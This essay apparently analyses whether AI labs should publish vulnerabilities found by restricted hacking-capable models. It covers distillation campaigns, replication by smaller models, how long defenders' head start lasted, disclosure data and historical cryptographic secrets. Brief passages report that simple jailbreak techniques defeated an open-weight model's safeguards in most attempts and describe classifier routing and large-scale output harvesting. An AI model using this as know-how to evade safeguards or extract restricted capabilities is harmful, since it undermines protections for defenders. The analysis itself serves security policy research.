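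Later counts are much higher. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

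Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but the US government has made similar ones. A White House memorandum of 23 April, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by groups based mainly in China. Just Security added that the public record did not yet show how much any one company depended on distillation. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) called distillation the core of six companies' AI development. The advisory's details need some care, because it dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used.

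How much a student model gains from distillation is also disputed. The White House memorandum said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) disagrees in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing GLM-5.1, an earlier version of Z.ai's open-weight model. Critics allege that Z.ai distilled it from Claude Opus 4.6, but it beat Opus 4.6 on a private set of ten hacking tests built from unpublished flaws. If the allegation is true, the result shows that a student can outperform its teacher, but not how much distillation contributed, because Z.ai also trained the model in other ways.

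All these companies could question the model, which readers of published findings cannot do. They chose the topics and could keep asking. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies also report that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Moonshot could collect that data because Fable 5 was open to the public. A developer that released only findings would prevent this kind of data collection.

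Withholding the strongest model does not stop rivals from learning from the developer's weaker ones. Fable 5 was not on sale for most or all of the period covered by Anthropic's letter, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale. But Anthropic told lawmakers that the campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" hacking skill sooner. If that is right, a developer that withholds its strongest model but sells weaker ones has only partly protected the skill.

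### When a thousand examples are enough

Claude's findings are too few for anyone to copy its skill from them. By early November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports of flaws that Claude had found. Even if Anthropic had published them all, the February campaigns would have involved about 3,100 exchanges for each report. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, 5,087 exchanges took about two and a half minutes.

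But two studies from 2025 show that the number of published examples can be a poor guide to how much skill others can copy from them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable open-weight model, on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On a 30-problem competition for strong American secondary-school students, the model solved 15 problems after training, up from 8 before. Training on all 59,000 examples that the researchers had collected raised the score to 16.

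The examples did not all have to be correct. The researchers graded only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, but kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. They suggest that Qwen's original training had already included a lot of reasoning, and that the new examples taught it to use what it had learned.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reached 57.1% on the same competition with only 817 worked solutions, and ran comparisons that help explain why so few were enough. With the problems held fixed, the most fully explained solutions gave a score about 15 percentage points higher than the tersest ones. The receiving model mattered even more. An older Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 817 solutions, scored only 10%. A different set of 100,000 examples, with less careful reasoning, left the newer model at 6.5%, which was worse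 than the 16.5% it had scored before any extra training. (The two teams tested the untrained model differently, so their starting scores do not match.)

| Material | Number of examples | Reasoning included? | Who chose the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records and GitHub advisories for Claude's findings | 733 | Little or none | Anthropic |
| Training set of Ye and colleagues | 817 | Yes, in detail | The student's trainers |
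| Training set of Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | Yes | The student's trainers |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | Over 150,000 | In some cases | DeepSeek |
| All exchanges in the February account | Over 16 million | In some cases | The three companies |

Public notices of Claude's findings are nearly as numerous as the solutions in the smaller training set, so they are poor teaching material mainly because of their content. Readers of an advisory for Larder would learn that the library uses a number without checking it, and which version fixes the problem. The advisory would leave out how the model picked that part of the code, which ideas it dropped and how it tested the one that worked. Developers can already train on many years of advisories written by people, so a few thousand more in the same short form probably add very little.

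The other condition is that the receiving model already knows the subject. A strong rival may well meet it, because good open-weight models know a lot about code. For such a rival, short advisories are safe to publish mainly because they omit the reasoning.

Full analyses would be riskier. If a developer published several thousand detailed accounts of how its restricted model searched, went wrong and checked its work, it would release more examples than either study used, and of the most useful kind. How much a rival could learn from them is uncertain. Finding a flaw in a large program takes many steps with several tools, unlike solving a competition problem, which has a short answer that anyone can check, and neither study tested whether a thousand examples can teach it. Researchers have also found that training on harmless-looking outputs can raise another model's dangerous skills, so removing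 the dangerous details from an analysis may not be enough to prevent this.

A developer can reduce the risk by sending the full explanation to the maintainer and publishing only a short notice, though other defenders then learn less. This approach depends on maintainers keeping the reports private, and they have their own reasons to disclose them, as Stenberg had with curl's 45 findings.

### Showing a smaller model where to look

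A pointer can help someone immediately, without any training. Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Within two days of the announcement of Mythos Preview, he had published tests of how much of the model's work cheaper models could repeat. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes showing eight models one function (a self-contained block of code) from the operating system FreeBSD, which contained a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

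The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and the results show that a pointer to a subtle flaw helps only some models. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, worked out the whole problem from one request and proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD had made. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a second firm, Vidoc, found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

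Critics objected that finding the right place in the code is the hard part. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the smaller models' task to finding one beside two pieces of straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the smaller models received hints about what was wrong. Fort had acknowledged both points in the original article and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching without help.

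Follow-up tests strengthened the objection. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

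False alarms matter much more in a real search. Suppose Larder has 2,000 functions, one of which contains the unchecked number. A model that wrongly flags two thirds of the sound functions would produce about 1,300 false alarms along with the one real flaw. The real rate would probably be lower, because a newly repaired function looks much like a faulty one, but even a 5% rate would give 100 false alarms. An advisory that names the function saves the attacker from having to check them.

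Fort has two replies. First, a well-designed system narrows the search before the model sees any code, so showing a model one function is a fair test of the model's part in the process. Fort says Anthropic's published description of its system is very close to what AISLE and others had already built. Second, Fort points to AISLE's record on whole projects, set out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Using widely available models, AISLE found 20 of the 23 zero-days disclosed in three successive security releases of OpenSSL. In the last release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Fort compares finding flaws to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people can do as well as one genius.

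This record is good evidence that AISLE can find important flaws without Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence that AISLE matches the model, because Fort is promoting a competing product and counts only flaws with public credits, while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Nobody knows how hard each company searched the same code, either. The record also depends on AISLE's whole system and its staff's expertise, so it does not support the claim that a small model has the same skill once someone shows it the code. When a critic raised the snippet tests again in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort called them "toy experiments" and pointed to the record instead.

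Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview did help people find more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may come from other models, or from people searching harder after the announcement.

AISLE's successes are also weak evidence about copying, because the company was already finding flaws in OpenSSL in 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic could have learned from Mythos Preview. If Fort is right, rivals did not need Anthropic's findings, because they could already do much of the discovery work themselves. Withholding the model would then protect less than Anthropic hoped, whatever it published. Fort concedes more on exploits. None of the smaller models found Mythos Preview's way around the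 main obstacle to attacking the FreeBSD flaw, even when shown the flaw and told about the obstacle. Some suggested alternatives, but nobody tested them.

A pointer to one flaw also gives little help in finding others. After FreeBSD fixed the flaw that Anthropic publicised, AISLE searched the operating system and found three more in different parts of the code. Anthropic's finding may have drawn attention to FreeBSD, but it did not show anyone where those three were. An analysis that explains a whole family of mistakes would help more, because readers could look for the same kind of mistake in other software.

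Publishing tools and prompts could pass on more skill than publishing a list of flaws. If much of the skill lies in the system around the model, a developer that publishes its working code and instructions gives that part away directly. AISLE would gain little because it has already built such a system, but people with less experience could gain a lot. They may not have to wait for a developer to publish anything, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that anyone can already download software that organises AI agents for attacks and automates each step. These people lack a strong enough model, so publishing tools becomes more dangerous as open-weight models improve.

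### Knowing that it can be done

An announcement that contains no findings can still help a rival by raising its estimate of its own chance of success. Suppose a company could spend $10 million trying to build a model that finds flaws well, and success would be worth $30 million. If the company thinks its chance of success is 20%, the attempt is worth $6 million on average, which is less than it costs. If a competitor's announcement raises that estimate to 60%, the attempt is worth $18 million, so the company has a good reason to try even though it has learned nothing new about how to build the model.

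There is little public evidence that published findings help others copy a model's skill, partly because companies rarely explain why they change their plans. The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues write that OpenAI demonstrated this ability without sharing its method, and that many groups then tried to replicate it. DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level in early 2025. But these groups knew more than that such a model was possible. OpenAI had said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and people could use o1 and see how it behaved. US agencies also say that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models. Nobody can tell how much of R1's success came from o1's example.

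The rumour that prompted OpenAI to search for the Navier–Stokes proof is a more direct case, but it concerned a single result, and OpenAI already had the models it needed. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how closely rivals watch one another. But MiniMax could query that model, which is much more useful than knowing that it exists.

The effect of announcing Mythos Preview is especially hard to determine. Other companies were already improving their models' coding and security skills, and Fort notes that the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level on its hacking tests. The announcement may have led some companies to spend more on this work or start it sooner, but they would probably have done much of it anyway.

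A developer that releases findings cannot easily keep its capability secret. Sending reports without mentioning a new model might work for a while, since rivals could not infer one from a notice as brief as OpenBSD's. But once hundreds of projects receive good reports of old flaws from the same company within a few weeks, maintainers will discuss them with each other and rivals will guess the reason.

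## How long the head start lasted and what it achieved

A developer's head start ends once a rival gains the restricted model's skill, whether by training on another model's answers or through its own research. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that Project Glasswing had given defenders time to act before malicious users had similar models, but that such models "have now arrived".

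Those dates are nearly six months apart, but the head start ended sooner. How much sooner depends on whom the defenders were trying to stay ahead of. Criminals gain little if a second company builds an equally capable model and also restricts it, but they gain a great deal if anyone can download such a model.

### When others caught up

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, did about as well on some hacking tests but was clearly worse at building exploits. ExploitBench measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when turning known flaws into working exploits. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. On a separate test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Epoch AI explains that many early comparisons did not show this difference because both models were already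 close to the maximum score.

Some of the difference may be due to spending. The Decoder reports that running ExploitBench cost about $36,400 with Mythos Preview and $3,100 with GPT-5.5, for almost the same number of attempts. It suggests that OpenAI could have narrowed the gap by using more computing power.

By 23 June OpenAI had improved a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. OpenAI therefore took at most eleven weeks to catch up on those tests. But both companies offered their least restricted security models only to users they had approved, so an attacker still could not get access to them just by opening an account.

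Anthropic launched a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public in June. Users can't access most of its hacking skill, because classifiers pass hacking requests to a weaker model. Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks for bypassing safeguards did not work on the protected Claude models they tested.

Z.ai removed that barrier when it published GLM-5.3's weights after the two-week delay, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. It had announced the model on 14 August. According to Axios, Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying a model's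 weights.

Z.ai had added software to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusal training, and in tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They also found that GLM-5.3 built browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how close that competitor comes to its own restricted model.

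| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| March | Launch partners are already using Mythos Preview | A few large organisations |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more organisations |
| By 23 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | Users approved by OpenAI as well |
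| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The head start lasted a little under five months, measured from the announcement to the day anyone could download a similar model. It ended because a rival released that model, not because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview's hacking skill to everyone.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one, then counting the months between their releases. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in hacking skill at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

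AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range for the lag because it varied by task. On 70 short exercises, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also used a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep to a long plan.

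| Who measured | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's own security tests | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | An index of many security tests | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Several | Published benchmarks | About 8 months |

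The two government bodies agree about the earlier model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The results for GLM-5.3 conflict, because Anthropic's browser test shows it had almost caught up with Mythos Preview, while Barry's index places it at the level of January or February, six to seven months before its announcement, and so not yet level with Mythos Preview.

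Both can be right, because GLM-5.3 is probably better at some parts of hacking than others. Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws, which is close to building a browser exploit but different from running a whole attack. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind the leading closed ones.

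Lbath and colleagues' figure is longer, perhaps partly because they measure how soon a skill spreads after a leading company first demonstrates it, which can be before the company releases anything. Their survey also suggests that the head start differed between skills. By October 2025, AI agents had already found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help, and within months open-weight models could also find and confirm them. Anthropic therefore had a much clearer lead in building exploits than in finding flaws when it announced Mythos Preview.

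A gap measured in months is also a poor forecast when the best models improve in jumps. In June, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind by AISI's and CAISI's measures, but it scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. They began to do so almost at once. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, and GLM-5.3 followed three weeks later.

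These estimates exclude price. At the developers' advertised rates, one full-length run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

### What five months allowed

A head start helps only with flaws that defenders find early enough to fix before it ends. For Glasswing's first members, it lasted about 4.7 months. A browser maker that can repair a flaw and update most users within a month had more than three and a half months to search. Larder's volunteers and the hospital together need four months to repair a flaw and install the update, so only flaws found in roughly the first three weeks would have been fixed on the hospital's machines by the end of August.

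The 150 or so organisations that gained access later, on 2 June, had less than three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If they install updates as slowly as the hospital, they could not have finished a single repair in that time. The launch partners, many of which have large security teams and install updates quickly, had the longest head start because they had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

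Some maintainers who received only the findings also did not fix the flaws in time. At least six in ten of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May still had no known fix in early November.

Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. In that world, governments would put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". GLM-5.3 doesn't yet run on an ordinary desktop computer, because its 320 billion parameters take up about 160 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. The argument is convincing about the long run, but it doesn't show that a delay is worthless, because flaws repaired during the delay stay repaired.

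### What Glasswing's members disclosed

The most detailed evidence about how defenders used their time comes from Mosk, who studied the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The data include all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, and 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigns each flaw to the firm whose product contains it, so a flaw that Google finds in Apple's software counts as Apple's.

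Mosk compares the change in disclosed flaws at the Glasswing firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Many firms were disclosing more flaws in 2026, so looking at the Glasswing firms alone would overstate Mythos Preview's effect. The Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and Anthropic barred them from all its models throughout that time. The comparison works only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Mythos Preview. The two groups' disclosures did not diverge significantly in the months before the Glasswing firms had access, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, it found no effect.

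The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 more flaws per firm per month, on top of a pre-launch level of 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, and flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

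| Compared with | Months covered | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The same firms and nine Russian ones | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

The Russian firms hardly affect the result because they had only ten recorded flaws in total. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms matters more. Those firms resemble the Glasswing members more closely and could use public American models, but this comparison gives a much smaller and less certain estimate. Mosk had to end it in May because some of the firms may have gained access in June. Disclosures rose most after the comparison ended, so the 40% estimate may be too low for the whole period. The 120% estimate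 may include some effects of being a large American vendor in 2026.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from people using Mythos Preview. The clearest sign that the model helped is that published finds by the average Glasswing firm's own security staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. But these finds account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if they include flaws that a vendor lists without crediting anyone. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited in 2024. Since outsiders did not have Mythos Preview, some of the rise may come from newcomers using public models to search famous products.

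Established outside researchers shifted towards other firms' code after the launch. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, and it is small per person, at about one flaw fewer every two years even among those who had specialised in Glasswing code. The shift could still benefit firms without the model if experienced researchers search their code instead.

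The rise in disclosures did not slow repairs. Glasswing vendors fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative at least about as quickly as before, and Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix. But Mosk can observe only flaws that firms have disclosed. The 13 firms together made roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, while Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 came from all the partners, not only these firms, but it suggests that most of the flaws the partners found in the spring were still secret when GLM-5.3 came out.

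### Whether attackers did less damage

Mosk also checked CISA's catalogue and a larger one kept by VulnCheck to see whether attackers had exploited the newly disclosed flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

After the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, the same as before. The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall just because firms publish more of them. If attackers use six of the 400 flaws that a group of firms publishes in a month, the share is 1.5%. If the firms then publish 1,000 and attackers still use six, the share falls to 0.6%, even though no one has prevented an attack.

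The fall is also less certain than it looks. Compared with the Chinese firms, it is statistically clear over one month but not over three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is clear over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established". The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, although they rule out a doubling.

The result is still useful because many people had worried that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. The new flaws were not obviously harmless, since a widely used scoring system rated them just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers may have had enough other flaws to use, or too few people to try them all.

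If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days, in Mosk's narrower sense, should eventually fall, but it has not fallen yet. Mosk points out that before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and that with only about four a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect.

### Evidence about vetted access

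All of this evidence concerns vetted access, because the 13 firms had the model, while volunteers like Larder's would have received only reports. If such volunteers fixed a flaw that Anthropic had reported to them, the CVE record would normally fall outside Mosk's Glasswing group, so the study may count some of the benefit of findings-only release as part of the background.

In one of Mosk's checks, the estimated rise in disclosures falls to about 100% without Google and grows to about 140% without the Linux Foundation. The second result means the foundation's disclosures grew less than those of most other members. This is a small hint about open source, because the foundation is the partner closest to open-source projects. But the foundation also had access to the model, and one organisation is not enough to support a general claim.

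A proper test of findings-only release would compare projects that received Anthropic's reports with similar projects that received none, and would track the fixes until users had installed them. Mosk's study cannot track installation even for the 13 firms, because a CVE record does not show who has updated. The study suggests that capable security teams can make good use of a head start. It does not show whether volunteers can do the same with reports alone, and the dashboard figures for open-source fixes are much less encouraging.

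### Two readings of the calm

Lbath and colleagues looked for changes across the whole industry. CVE records in 2026 were 2.3 times their 2025 level, and a larger share of the flaws were critical or high in severity. Severe bugs that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code turned up several times as often as before. They also collected 503 statements by AI companies, vendors, maintainers, government agencies and others about what would follow, and compared the most common expectations with ten years of public records. Neither the median time to fix a flaw nor the median time from disclosure to attack had noticeably changed.

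In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software would probably increase over the following months. Neither Mosk's figures nor the survey's show a clear increase.

On a hopeful reading, defenders used their time well. Vendors published more than twice as many flaws without taking longer on each, so they must have fixed far more, and attackers did not take advantage of the extra information. Restricting the strongest models may have helped by making it harder for attackers to turn so many fixes into exploits at once.

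On a less hopeful reading, the records end too early to show the danger. The survey's 2026 attack figures stop in July. Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms covers only flaws published by the end of May, and its one-month comparison with Chinese firms includes none published after August. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so nearly all of this evidence comes from before many attackers could use a model of this class. The median time to fix also leaves out the thousands of flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

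It may also be that attackers were not short of exploits. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which already has brokers for stolen access and markets for hacking tools. Saxe expects bigger changes once criminals use private AI agents for many tasks at once, such as breaking in, staying hidden and moving through a victim's network. If Saxe is right, a better tool for writing exploits would have little effect at first, and the calm would be weak evidence of how well the defenders had done.

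The dates seem to better support the less hopeful reading as a guide to the future. However, the records are evidence against the fear that many new disclosures would by themselves lead to many attacks within weeks.

### The first months after GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, argued in October 2026 that few serious attacks had followed GLM-5.3's release. If a free model gave criminals most of Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, one might expect to have heard about it by then. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because a sudden wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would be hard to miss, whatever tools the attackers had used.

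The lack of attacks linked to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the model isn't helping attackers. A company that runs a closed model can search its own records for misuse, and Anthropic has reported several such cases. Nobody keeps equivalent records for copies that people run on their own machines. Investigators who find an exploit on a victim's server usually can't tell which model helped to write it, or whether any model did. If they could identify GLM-5.3's part in one attack out of twenty, and it had helped with ten serious attacks, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that they had linked none of them to the model.

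Two months is also a short time, because attackers have to learn how to use a new model, choose victims and break into their systems, and victims may take a long time to notice. In Mosk's data, the first public sign that attackers were using a flaw in a Chinese product, typically a router or camera, came a median of 175 days after the flaw was published. At that pace, for half of such exploited flaws published in mid-September 2026, the first public sign of attacks would appear after early March 2027.

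Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. If Larder's volunteers could pay for the hardware and find the time, they could now search their own code, without applying for access, using a model that builds browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview does.

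## Cases from cryptography

The flaws described so far were mistakes in code, which developers can patch. In cryptography, a model can also find a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method. No patch will restore the method's strength, so everyone who relies on it has to *migrate* to a different method.

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194, was a mistake in code. Programs use wolfSSL to encrypt connections and to check certificates, the digital documents that confirm a website's identity. The library left out some of the checks, so an attacker might have been able to forge a certificate and pose as another site. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, both Claude and the maintainers rated the flaw critical. According to the official record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), the maintainers reserved the CVE number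 on 30 March and published it on 9 April. The signature method itself was unaffected, so users only needed to install version 5.9.1, which fixed the flaw.

If the encryption method itself were weak, the hospital could not fix the problem alone, because the clinics that receive its scans have to use the same method. Standards bodies would have to approve a replacement, and vendors would have to build it into their products. This can take more than a decade. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for computing fingerprints of data, but the main browsers accepted certificates that relied on it until 2017. A developer that keeps such a weakness secret to protect people may therefore have to do so for years.

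### The secret behind DES

In 1973 the US government's standards bureau asked for a cipher that could protect sensitive data outside the military. IBM's design, which the National Security Agency (NSA) helped to revise, became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, using eight tables of numbers called S-boxes. Anyone could read the whole design, but neither IBM nor the NSA fully explained how they had chosen the numbers in the S-boxes.

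Critics, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, worried that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. The tables did not look random. The key was also only 56 bits long, short enough that a rich government might be able to try every key.

In fact, the designers had chosen the tables to make DES stronger. By 1974 IBM's team knew of *differential cryptanalysis*, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt related messages. The NSA knew of it too. Team member Don Coppersmith explained in a 1994 article that they had designed DES to resist this attack and then agreed with the NSA to keep their reasons secret. Publishing the reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

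Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, independently discovered differential cryptanalysis and presented it in 1990. DES was unusually resistant to the technique. Their best attack on the full cipher, published two years later, needed the encrypted versions of about 140 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Small changes to the tables used in DES made it much weaker. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was far easier to break than DES.

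The published tables protected users against differential cryptanalysis without revealing the technique for about 16 years. Like a patch, they contained some information about the attack they guarded against, but outsiders could tell only that someone had chosen them carefully, not why. This case is encouraging for findings-only release. But few people outside governments studied how to break ciphers in the 1970s, and none of them could use thousands of AI agents to analyze the tables.

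The secrecy also had drawbacks. Users could not settle whether the NSA had weakened DES, and the designers of other ciphers did not know about an attack they needed to resist. The people who kept the secret may also have missed other attacks. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different technique, linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages to break DES, and the designers do not seem to have chosen the tables to resist it. DES's short key had been a publicly known weakness from the beginning, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in under three days by trying one after another.

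### A British secret that lasted four years

At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. This was *public-key cryptography*, which now protects almost every web connection. GCHQ did not make the work public until 1997.

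Researchers outside the agency soon had the same ideas. Diffie and Hellman published theirs in 1976, including a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ therefore had Cocks's method to itself for less than four years, and Williamson's for about two. It kept its work secret for another 20 years, although students could read about the same methods in textbooks.

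Outsiders had neither a published design to study nor an announcement that a solution existed. Several people worked on the problem because the spread of computer networks had made it important. Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer because fewer outsiders were looking for it, though two cases are too few to establish that. Both secrets also eventually came out. A discovery that an agency has kept secret for 50 years would not appear in the history books, so the known cases may make secrets seem shorter-lived than they are.

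### Google's withheld circuits

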